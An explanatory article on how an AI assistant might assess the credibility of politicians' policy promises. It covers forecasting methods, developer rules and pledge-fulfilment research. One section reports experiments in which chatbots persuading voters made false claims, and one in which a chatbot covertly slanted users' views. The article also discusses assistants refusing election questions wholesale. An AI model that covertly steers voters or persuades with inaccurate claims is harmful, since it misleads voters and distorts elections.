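# How an AI assistant should judge whether a politician's policy promise is credible

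## What does it mean for a policy promise to be credible?

A policy promise, or pledge, is a public commitment by a candidate or party to an action or result specific enough to check later. Voters have to decide which pledges to believe, and some ask AI assistants like ChatGPT or Claude for help, with questions such as "Is this candidate's plan realistic?"

Suppose a candidate promises, "In our first year we will pass a law that makes landlords insulate every rented home within four years, and tenants' heating bills will fall by a fifth." A voter who asks whether this promise is credible is asking four questions. Will the candidate try to do this once in office (attempt)? Will the legislature pass the law (enactment)? Will landlords insulate as many homes as promised, on time and at the promised cost (delivery)? Will the insulation cut bills by roughly a fifth (effect)?

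The answers can differ a great deal. Suppose the party has included the idea in three manifestos and it costs the treasury almost nothing, so the party will almost certainly attempt it. The party also expects a comfortable majority, so the bill should pass. But the law leaves inspection to local councils, which have no money for inspectors, and four years later landlords have insulated perhaps a third of the homes. Many tenants in those homes keep their rooms warmer instead of paying less. An assistant that had answered "yes, realistic" would have been right about attempt and enactment but wrong about the outcome tenants care about. Conversely, a tax with good evidence behind it may have no chance in a hostile legislature. Since each part depends on the ones before it, the whole promise can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely part.

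### Trying is only the start

Economists often use "credible" more narrowly, to mean only that the politician will try to keep the promise. *Reputation and Rhetoric in Elections* (Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite, 2005) models candidates who care only about which policy they get. If there is just one election, the winner will choose the policy they like best, and voters know this, so no promise can change anyone's mind. With repeated elections, voters can stop believing a candidate who has broken a promise, so the winner has to weigh the one-off gain from breaking a promise against the value of being believed in future.

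In the model, policies lie on a line from −1 to 1, and each candidate has a favourite point on it. Voters believe a promise from a candidate with a clean record if and only if it lies within a distance d(δ) of that point, where δ is how much future elections matter to the candidate. This depends on the candidate's patience and chance of running again. The more a reputation is worth, the further candidates can credibly promise to go from their own preferences. Aragonès and colleagues give the example of Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican candidate for US president, who met with scepticism when he promised tax cuts after years of arguing against them.

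This account is useful only for explaining why politicians try to keep their word. In the model, the winner implements a policy without being held up by a legislature or an underfunded council. Voters also know exactly what each candidate wants, whereas real voters have to guess this from speeches and voting records.

A promise can be kept even when the politician who made it tried to break it. Donald Trump promised in 2016 not to cut Social Security, the US public pension. As president he proposed cuts, but Congress ignored them, and the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact rated the promise as kept. Fox News reported that the rating drew wide criticism on social media. PolitiFact gave this rating because it judges promises by outcomes and ignores intentions, but the rating would have misled a voter who wanted to know what Trump would try to do next.

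Enactment is an equally poor guide to what follows it. Full Fact's *Broken promises?* (2025), a British fact-checking charity's review of the Labour government's first year, points out that a government with a large majority can pass a bill fairly easily without voters noticing any improvement in their lives. Even full delivery doesn't show that a promise made a difference. Labour promised two million extra appointments a year in England's National Health Service and exceeded that target, but Full Fact found that the rise was smaller than the previous year's, under the Conservatives. Judging a policy's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway. For example, if gas prices collapsed, tenants' bills could fall by a fifth even if no homes were insulated.

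### Facts and values

None of the four questions is about whether the goal is good. Voters can decide whether landlords ought to pay for warmer homes, and an assistant can estimate the insulation plan's chances without taking a view on that. Fact-checkers follow the same rule. *Trump says he's kept all of his campaign promises* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) reports on PolitiFact's tracker of 75 promises that Trump made for his second term. It states that the ratings involve no value judgement and that readers can decide for themselves whether they want him to keep his word.

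The line between facts and values is not perfectly clear, though. Judging whether a plan will work requires a standard of success, and choosing that standard can introduce a value judgment unnoticed. The safest standard is the benefit the candidate claimed, here a fifth off heating bills. An assistant that marked the plan down for doing too little about carbon emissions would be replacing the candidate's aim with another. It could still report that rents will probably rise, if the evidence points that way, because that is a forecast. Weighing that rise against a warmer home would again require a value judgment.

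### Actions, results and vague words

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, the political scientists Thomson, Royed and colleagues count a statement as a pledge only if it commits a party to one specific action or outcome and observers can later check whether it happened. This definition includes promises of action, which concern what the government itself does, such as signing an order or passing a law, and promises of results, which concern the state of the world afterwards.

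Politicians promise both actions and results, and results depend partly on forces that no government controls. Trump promised to pardon the defendants of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, which a president can do alone, and he did it on his first day. He also promised to bring down the price of everyday goods. Jacobson and Sherman found that by February 2026 gasoline and some groceries had become cheaper, while housing, electricity and medical care cost more than when he took office. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* pairs one promise of each kind from the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto: to give parents access to maps of school buildings, and to reduce net migration. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, Thomson and Schneider (2026) attribute the failure of British promises on migration partly to European free-movement rules and employers' demand for foreign workers.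 They also note that global supply chains weaken the effect of the tariffs and subsidies with which US presidents try to bring back factory jobs.

So a promise of action depends mostly on attempt and enactment, while a promise of results depends on all four parts and some luck. Promises of action are therefore more likely to be kept, but that doesn't make them better promises. The insulation plan promises both an action (the law) and a result (lower bills), and an assistant should give a separate answer for each.

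Some promises are too vague to assess for credibility, even when the language is firm. Thomson and colleagues count "we support" as a pledge if the thing supported is testable, but treat "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric. Trained researchers disagree about which statements are pledges. When nine of them coded part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, average agreement between pairs was 74%. In a separate test, seven researchers used the same evidence to judge whether governments had fulfilled 40 pledges, and average agreement between pairs was 93%. Identifying what a party has promised therefore seems harder than judging whether it kept the promise.

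Fact-checkers also struggle to judge vague promises. Labour promised to train "thousands more" midwives without giving a baseline, and not to raise National Insurance, a payroll tax, on "working people" without defining the term. In March 2025 Full Fact found 12 of the 51 pledges it was then tracking difficult or impossible to rate. A verdict can depend on a single word. Full Fact's *Our Government Tracker’s verdict on whether Labour has broken its manifesto commitments* examines a pledge on income tax "rates". The headline rates have not gone up, but longer freezes on the thresholds mean that people will pay more than they otherwise would, so the charity rated the pledge "unclear or disputed". Full Fact also found vague wording and misleading numbers in the 2019 manifestos of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

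An assistant should settle what a promise means before judging it. Full Fact's staff first ask what a fair-minded voter would have understood by the pledge, what period and which parts of the country it covers, and how anyone is likely to measure progress, according to the charity's *Government Tracker FAQs*. An assistant can turn the answers into resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for what will count as keeping the promise, by when and on whose data. For the insulation plan, these might read: "Four years after the law takes effect, the official housing survey shows that at least 95% of rented homes meet the standard." If the wording allows several readings, the assistant should say which one it is judging.

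An AI assistant cannot simply dismiss vague promises, because voters do not classify promises the way researchers do. In *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021) showed about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark political statements with varying features. Respondents treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. The assistant should also not treat precision as a sign of commitment. Research on the US Congress described by the Illinois News Bureau found that candidates make more specific appeals in tight races, and that specificity does not indicate how interested they are in pursuing the issue.

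### Supposing the candidate wins

An assistant should make a conditional forecast, estimating how likely a candidate is to carry out a promise if elected, because voters want to know what would follow from electing that candidate. An unconditional forecast would also depend on the candidate's chance of winning. For example, a candidate with a 20% chance of winning has at most a 20% chance of carrying out a programme in office.

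Forecasting platforms already handle such questions. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which people forecast the same event twice, once supposing that a condition comes true and once supposing that it does not. Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition matches what happens. One pair concerned the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, and its condition was that a state removed or blocked Trump from a primary ballot. The condition resolved "no", so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" branch, with its forecast of 98%, and kept the "if no" branch, with its forecast of 99%. A forecast about what a losing candidate would have done in office would also be annulled, so nobody would find out whether it was accurate.

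An estimate conditional on an outsider winning should assume the legislature that would come with the victory, not today's, because an outsider who wins has probably benefited from a large swing that may also have brought in friendly legislators. Whether the condition names a person or a party also matters. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister in July 2026, Full Fact kept tracking the pledges because they were Labour's. If the promised event's probability differs depending on whether the condition is met, that does not prove the winner would cause the difference, since, as Metaculus notes, a single factor may drive both the condition and the event.

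### Putting a number on it

An estimate usually starts with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the thing happened. If 45 of 50 comparable bills became law, the base rate for enactment is 90%. The set of past cases treated as similar is called the reference class, and it is hard to choose because a promise fits several. The insulation law belongs with all pledges by governing parties, with housing laws, and with duties on private owners that local councils have to enforce, and each class may give a different base rate. The broadest class has the most data. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson) reports that governments in most countries act on a majority of their pledges, but that finding is little help in predicting heating bills. Narrower classes are more like the insulation law but contain fewer cases. No formula settles the choice, so an assistant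 should name the class it used.

An assistant can draw such cases from what it retained of its training data, from pages it finds by searching the web, or from both. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word and then trained further to answer questions. The training data ends at some date. *PledgeTracker* (2025), a system for following pledges, combines Google Search with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model that can search the web. The training data may well include a famous count of past pledges, but it will not include last week's manifesto, so an assistant that judges the manifesto without searching or having the text in front of it is guessing.

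Once the outcomes are in, the Brier score shows how far off the probabilities were. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three invented promises:

| Promise | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the insulation law within a year | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
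| Open 40 clinics by the end of the term | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Halve train delays | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who leaned the same way on each promise but was certain, saying 100%, 100% and 0%, would have scored 0.33 because they were wrong about the clinics.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. Squaring achieves this. If a promise truly has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and one who says 100% can expect 0.30. With plain gaps in place of squares, as Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, explains, the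 extreme answer would win. Brier also showed that a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another does best by stating the base rate every time. (His original formula adds up the gaps for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.)

Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other figure. One failed promise that had a 70% forecast therefore doesn't show poor calibration; judging that takes many cases. Kolassa works through an example with 64 predictions. Of the 12 events given a 75% chance, nine happened, exactly matching the forecast, but two of the eight events given no chance also happened. Good calibration alone is not very useful, however. Thirty of the 64 events happened, so a forecaster who said 47% every time would have been almost perfectly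 calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

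## Should an AI assistant judge a politician's promise at all?

A voter who asks whether the insulation plan is realistic could get three different replies. The assistant could decline to judge and suggest a fact-checking site. It could report only that supporters expect lower bills and landlords' groups expect higher rents. Or it could give its own estimate, saying that the law will almost certainly pass but that there is perhaps a one in ten chance that landlords will finish the work on time, since councils have no money for inspectors.

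Many voters already consult chatbots about politics. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) cite a survey by Luettgau and colleagues that found up to 13% of eligible British voters, or roughly six million people, used conversational AI during the 2024 general election. The share is probably higher now. Peters and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that 24% of people used generative AI to look for information each week, double the share a year earlier. Some developers have built chatbots for elections, such as ElectoMate and wahl.chat, which explain party platforms in generated text. Older voting advice tools match voters to parties with a fixed questionnaire.

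### Declining to judge

The main argument for declining to judge is accountability. Full Fact publishes its verdicts where ministers and rival parties can read and dispute them. A chatbot gives its verdict in a private conversation, where the only person who could notice a mistake is a voter who asked because they didn't know the answer. The chatbot's developer may also have an interest in the verdict, for instance if the candidate has promised to regulate AI or speed up permits for data centres. In 2024, as a precaution, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections.

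Referring a voter to other sources helps only if someone has already assessed the promise. Fact-checkers mostly track the promises of national governments, and they do so after the election, while the voter wants to know beforehand. Probably nobody has examined a city council candidate's plans.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models' behaviour, says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, since withholding useful information has downsides of its own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. That seems too strong for campaign promises, since an assistant that refuses to assess any party's pledges doesn't obviously favour the government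 over the opposition. But it does favour candidates who promise more than they can deliver, because they have the most to lose from an honest assessment.

An assistant should still decline some questions, such as "Who should I vote for?", because answering would mean weighing the voter's values for them. It can help instead by asking which issues they care about. If it has no way to read the manifesto, it should say so, and it can invite the voter to paste in the text.

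### Reporting both sides

Many political disagreements are about values, and for those the best answer is often to report both sides without giving a verdict. For example, OpenAI's sample reply to a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise sets revenue for public services against the risk that wealthy people and companies move their money abroad. It ends by noting that the decision involves views about fairness as well as efficiency. This works well because the question is about what should be done.

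Peters and colleagues give a philosophical reason for such restraint. They argue that democracy depends on citizens who can form, hold and revise their beliefs independently. A chatbot that stands between citizens and the original sources can interfere with this by getting the content wrong, slanting the delivery, or misrepresenting how certain the evidence is. A both-sides answer is meant to avoid the slant, but on factual questions it often expresses doubt even though the evidence is clear, which Peters and colleagues count as a failure of calibration.

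In the inspectors example, the party says that councils will cope, and its opponents say that they won't. An assistant that reports only this tells the voter almost nothing, since parties nearly always disagree about each other's plans. It could instead look up the councils' budgets, or find out what happened when an earlier government gave councils a similar duty. Reporting the dispute as even would also reward unsupported claims, because a party could make any well-documented problem seem disputed by denying it. Presenting two claims as equally well supported when the evidence for them differs is usually called false equivalence.

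An assistant that only describes a promise can still be biased, because someone has to choose which critics to quote and how much space they get. It can even misrepresent a single party's position. Peters and colleagues gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash) short passages on where parties stood in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and asked them to explain each position. A panel of other models scored the answers. In the German test, the average score was 97% when the passage was clear, but 80% when the researchers added a passage that contradicted it. The models also tended to soften the parties' language, and some results changed with the party's name, which suggests that the models were drawing on prior beliefs about the parties.

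### Giving an estimate

An assistant that estimates how credible a promise is answers the voter's question. Askell and colleagues compare a good assistant to a friend with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge, who speaks frankly about your situation and isn't held back by fear of liability. A friend who knew housing policy would tell you that the law will pass but hardly anyone will enforce it.

Unlike the other two replies, an estimate with reasons is also something people can correct. A voter who knows that their council has just hired 20 inspectors can see which part of the reasoning to discount. Four years later, anyone can compare the forecast with the housing survey, which they couldn't do if the assistant had only reported what each side said.

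Besides their survey, Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials with about 2,900 people in total, and found that people who talked to an AI system about political issues learned as much as people who searched the internet themselves. This is reassuring about facts that someone can check today. Forecasts are harder, and a voter may not notice the difference if the assistant states both in the same confident tone.

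The comparison with a friend fails because an assistant advises far more people. A friend who is wrong about the insulation law misleads you and perhaps a few others. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its choices about how to respond are more like policies than individual decisions. They have harmful requests in mind, but the exercise also applies to forecasts. Suppose an assistant underrates pledges by small parties because such parties have rarely governed and it has few past cases to go on. If a newspaper columnist made the same mistake, other columnists would disagree with her, but the assistant would repeat it to everyone who asked.

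### How much could an estimate sway voters?

Such mistakes matter because chatbots have changed people's political views in experiments, at least when researchers told the chatbots to try.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot arguing for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the US experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from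 using facts. Some of what they presented as fact was false, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Training a model further for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

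*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a limit to this power in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. A slight slant spread across everyday chats therefore seems to change opinion much less than one conversation devoted to the issue can.

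A voter who asks about the insulation plan is having a conversation devoted to the issue, but an assistant that gives a fair estimate isn't arguing for a side, which ought to weaken its influence. None of these experiments measured the effect of a neutral estimate, so we can only guess its size. Lin and colleagues' finding about facts is a reason not to assume it is zero, since a reasoned estimate consists of facts and evidence. People in the experiments were persuaded by a mixture of true and false claims.

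Suppose, using invented numbers, that six million British voters consult chatbots, a tenth of them ask about the same pledge, and a wrong estimate changes the vote of one in a hundred of those who ask. That is 6,000 votes, or about nine in each of the 650 constituencies, which would rarely decide a seat. But if the assistant made similar mistakes about 30 of one party's pledges, the total could approach 180,000 votes. A consistent lean against one party is therefore much more dangerous than an occasional error.

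When an assistant estimates whether a promise is credible, it should show the evidence so that the voter can check it, and make clear which parts are forecasts. It should answer the question without pressing the point if the voter disagrees. Developers should avoid training it to be convincing, since the results of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that this would make it less accurate.

### What developers tell their models

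Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about political topics, but the rules leave room for all three replies.

Askell and colleagues rightly want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should lean towards giving balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not offer political opinions unless asked. It should also be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, and try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

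That last condition is hard to apply to promises. Researchers may broadly agree on how much energy insulation saves, but nobody will have studied whether these particular councils will enforce this law. If "a lack of empirical consensus" includes questions that nobody has studied, Claude should offer several perspectives on almost every pledge. If it means only questions that experts have studied and still disagree about, Claude can give an estimate for many pledges. The narrower reading is more sensible, because the broad one would have Claude inventing camps of opinion. The requirement to be comprehensive also supports the narrower reading, because an answer that left out the fact that most similar laws had missed their deadlines would not be comprehensive.

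OpenAI's 2025 rules divide questions by type. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance. "Will this plan cut heating bills?" is clearly closer to the first type, but it is about the future, so no reliable source can supply the answer.

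Where a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. For example, every large party might support a pledge to cut crime with longer sentences despite weak evidence for it, while the view with the best evidence has few defenders in politics. The rule doesn't settle which should count for more. Evidence should count for more when the question is what will happen, because popularity can help a law get through parliament without making it work.

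Other parts of the 2025 rules apply to promises less directly. The model must never steer users to pursue an agenda of its own, and OpenAI lists selective emphasis and refusal to engage as possible forms of steering. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a supporter and an opponent of the insulation plan should get the same probability. OpenAI also says that a student's mathematical proof should get the same mark whether the name on it is Mike or Maria. This principle would naturally extend to the name of the party on a manifesto. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes the company's bias test, which has about 500 questions written from different political perspectives.

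OpenAI has since revised its rules. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This matters when a voter asks, "How will the plan cut bills by a fifth?", which assumes that it will. A larger rewrite followed in October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can now take a side when asked, and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

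Estimating a plan's chances doesn't mean backing the candidate, so permission to take sides is largely beside the point. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more relevant passage, in which OpenAI warns against a model that substitutes its own judgement for people's. The company wants the model to point out relevant information and overlooked consequences, and to leave the decision to the user. An estimate of whether landlords will finish on time fits that description well. Mowshowitz considers the new rules similar to the old ones in practice. Judging a promise is often difficult, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

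Companies that build products on these models can change much of this behaviour. Askell and colleagues allow them to switch off Claude's balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice. OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A campaign could in principle build an app that assessed only its opponents' promises harshly. OpenAI rules out outside customisation of ChatGPT itself that would bias the answers in ways that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, but a voter who uses a third party's app has less protection.

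xAI took a bolder line than either company in 2025, when it instructed its Grok model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That is an argument for giving verdicts, but it offers little guidance on how much evidence a forecast needs. In any case, written rules show only what a company is aiming for. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the rules describe.

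### Legal limits

Governments have set rules on related matters without settling whether an AI assistant should judge a politician's promise. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) applies to language models that US federal agencies buy, so it doesn't govern what a company's public chatbot tells voters. The models agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and be politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts. A well-supported estimate of a promise's credibility seems compatible with them.

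Peters and colleagues read two European Union provisions, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act and Annex III of the AI Act, as requiring assessments of AI applications that influence civic and electoral processes. They note that no standard audit exists. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections, among other risks. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election's outcome or how people vote. A party's canvassing chatbot would fairly clearly qualify. A general assistant that estimates a pledge's chances may well fall outside this category because it is meant to inform. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

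Shortly before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with established voting advice tools and warned people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots ranked either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, often regardless of the views the testers had entered. The authority called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

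Assessing a pledge is a different task from advising on a vote, but a voter can turn the first into the second by asking about every pledge in every manifesto and then asking which party did best. An assistant can give an estimate for each pledge and still decline to pick the best party, because that choice would depend on how much the voter values, for example, a warmer home compared with a shorter wait for an operation.

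## How often do politicians keep their promises?

Parties that win office keep most of their promises, at least in part. Thomson and colleagues found this by tracking over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. An assistant that assumed, as many people do, that politicians usually break their promises would start with estimates that are too low. Using the same estimate for every country would also be a mistake, because governing parties kept fewer than half of their pledges in Italy but more than four in five in Britain.

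### Pledges in 12 countries

The researchers listed every pledge in each party's election programme, then used laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other sources to code each one as fully, partially or not fulfilled. The teams working on Italy and Spain recorded only whether a pledge was at least partially fulfilled, so the main comparisons use that looser standard for every country. A party that promised to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% but stopped at 17.5% therefore gets the same credit as one that cut it to 15%.

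Naurin and colleagues published results for each country in their 2019 book, and Diniz (2020) lists them in a review:

| Country | Governing parties' pledges kept at least partly |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Sweden | 79% |
| Portugal | 79% |
| Spain | 72% |
| Canada | 68% |
| Germany | 62% |
| United States | 62% |
| Netherlands | 57% |
| Ireland | 52% |
| Bulgaria | 52% |
| Austria | 50% |
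| Italy | 46% |

The countries near the top have mostly had one party governing alone, and those near the bottom have mostly had coalitions. According to Diniz, single parties with a majority in the legislature kept 74% of their pledges, and those without one kept 66%. Majority coalitions kept 53% and minority coalitions kept 59%, although there were very few minority coalitions.

Individual parties vary even more. The British Conservatives kept over 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's far-right Freedom Party kept 24% after it joined a coalition in 2000. The Freedom Party had little experience of national government and was divided internally.

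Some promises come true even though the party that made them lost. In an earlier version of their study, which covered 54 campaigns, Thomson and colleagues found that 45% of German opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled. Sometimes the governing parties had promised the same thing, or any government would have adopted the policy. Governments also borrow popular policies from their opponents. A pledge that several parties share is therefore more likely to be fulfilled than one that only one party supports, but it gives voters less reason to choose any one of those parties.

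### Why it helps to govern alone

A party that governs alone runs every ministry and has no partner to bargain with. Coalition partners often make promises that cannot all be kept. In the Dutch coalition that took office in 1994, the Labour Party had promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, and the Liberals had promised to freeze them. Labour got part of what it wanted, and the Liberals did not get their freeze. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats promised in 2010 to abolish university tuition fees, then went into government with the Conservatives, who opposed abolition.

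The earlier version of the study estimated that the odds of keeping a pledge were 66% lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government, after accounting for other differences between governments, such as economic growth and time in office. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A single-party government with a 74% chance of keeping a pledge has odds of about 2.8 to 1. Cutting those odds by 66% leaves slightly less than 1 to 1, or a chance of about 49%.

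Within a coalition, the prime minister's party had 85% higher odds of keeping a pledge than its partners. In a separate analysis of coalitions, the odds of a pledge being kept were nearly twice as high if another governing party had made a similar one. Holding the relevant ministry made no clear difference, perhaps because ministers are bound by what the partners have agreed. So an assistant shouldn't assume the insulation plan will be carried out just because its author is likely to get the housing ministry.

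Having a majority mattered less than one might expect. Sweden's single-party minority governments kept 87% of their pledges, compared with 68% for its majority coalition. A Canadian Liberal minority government kept 72% in just over a year. Single-party minority governments are usually formed by the largest party, which often sits near the political centre, making it hard for opponents on the left and right to unite against it. In the raw figures, minority governments were eight percentage points behind majority ones. But five of the 16 single-party minority governments in the earlier data were American, and US presidents' parties keep fewer pledges than most parties that govern alone elsewhere.

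It is harder to say whether governing alone causes the higher rates, because the countries where parties usually govern alone may differ in other ways. When Thomson and colleagues compared governments only with others in the same country, single-party governments still did better. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for factors such as which party held the prime ministership, so part of the advantage may come from holding that office.

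### What else changes the odds

Promises to maintain the status quo are the easiest to keep, and governing parties at least partly kept 89% of them. But these were only 755 of the 8,547 governing-party pledges in the earlier data. Leaving them out lowers the overall rate only from 59% to 56%, so parties still keep most of their promises to change things.

Each extra percentage point of average economic growth also raised the odds of keeping a pledge by about 12%, and each extra year in office raised them by at least a third. Growth brings in revenue for tax cuts and new programmes, though its effect was inconsistent when the researchers looked at single-party governments and coalitions separately. The odds of keeping a pledge were roughly half as high for parties that had never governed as for parties that were already in office when they made their pledges, possibly because a party that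 doesn't expect to win has less need to check whether its plans are workable.

*O cumprimento dos programas eleitorais em Portugal* (Belchior, Moury and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,367 Portuguese pledges made between 1995 and 2019 and found that governments kept long-term pledges as often as short-term ones. It also found that actors with the power to block a policy can significantly limit what a government carries out. In the 12-country data, by contrast, having a second legislative chamber or a federal system made no clear difference, but with so few countries, this is only weak evidence that such obstacles don't matter.

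Parties kept fewer pledges where the economy was more globalised, according to data on over 7,000 pledges by 57 parties that took office in 12 countries. Flows of goods, services and money mattered more than how open a country's laws were to trade. The effect was stronger for left-wing parties, which more often promise regulation and welfare spending. Such plans can conflict with trade or investment treaties, and companies that dislike them can threaten to move abroad.

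A changing world economy can also lead a government to abandon a promise it could have kept. The Australian Labor Party went into the 2022 election promising to keep tax cuts that its opponents had legislated, including one mainly for higher earners. In January 2024, after inflation and mortgage rates had risen, Labor roughly halved the gain for high earners and redirected the money to people on lower and middle incomes.

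An assistant should ask whether the particular plan conflicts with a treaty or depends on companies that could leave, rather than mark down every left-wing pledge. International rules also got in the way of a right-wing pledge, the British Conservatives' promise to cut net migration. The insulation plan doesn't conflict with a treaty, and the landlords it applies to can't move their houses abroad.

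Parties don't fully allow for these obstacles by promising less when they foresee a coalition or a weak economy. If they did, they would keep about the same share of their pledges whatever the conditions, but that share varies. Small parties write programmes describing what they would do if they governed alone. The US Republican Party regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. An ambitious pledge can please loyal supporters or give a party something to trade away in negotiations. An assistant therefore can't assume that a party has limited its promises to what it can get passed.

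### Journalists' trackers

Journalists also count kept promises, and their figures often look much worse. PolitiFact, which has tracked every US president since Barack Obama, says it rates a promise "Promise Kept" only if the president fully enacts it. Partial enactment gets a "Compromise", and the only other final rating is "Promise Broken". Until the president leaves office, a promise can also be rated "In the Works" or "Stalled".

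PolitiFact's *Obameter*, PolitiFact's *Trump-O-Meter* and PolitiFact's *Biden Promise Tracker* give these final counts, from which the percentages follow:

| President | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Share kept | Share kept or compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (two terms) | 255 | 146 | 125 | 48% | 76% |
| Trump (first term) | 24 | 23 | 55 | 24% | 46% |
| Biden | 33 | 32 | 34 | 33% | 66% |

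(PolitiFact says that it tracked 533 of Obama's promises, but its published ratings add up to 526.)

PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* tracks 75 promises for Trump's second term. By August 2026 it listed 15 as kept, three as compromises, three as broken, 22 as stalled and 32 as in the works. Presidents' scores rise as their terms go on, so the 20% kept so far doesn't show what share Trump will keep in the end. Obama had kept 26% of his promises when Holan counted them after two years, and 47% by the end of his first term, according to Holan (2013). Biden had kept about a quarter halfway through his term and a third by the end. Early counts also understate broken promises, because PolitiFact usually waits until later in a term to rate a promise as broken.

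Politicians look worse in the trackers than in the academic research mainly because people quote the trackers' share of promises fully kept, while the academic figures include partly kept ones. If compromises count as partly kept, the trackers' scores for one term are 73% for Obama, 46% for Trump and 66% for Biden. The average is 62%, the same as the academic rate for the United States. The close match is partly luck, because the American governments in the earlier version of the academic data all took office between 1977 and 1997. But it suggests that the two methods' results differ much less than their headline figures do.

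They also start from different lists of promises. Thomson and colleagues count every testable pledge in a written programme, including minor ones. PolitiFact chose 102 of Trump's most significant promises from speeches, interviews and debates, where candidates tend to be less careful. Some were promises of results that no president controls. For example, Trump said the economy would grow by 4% a year, but annual growth peaked at 2.9% in his first term.

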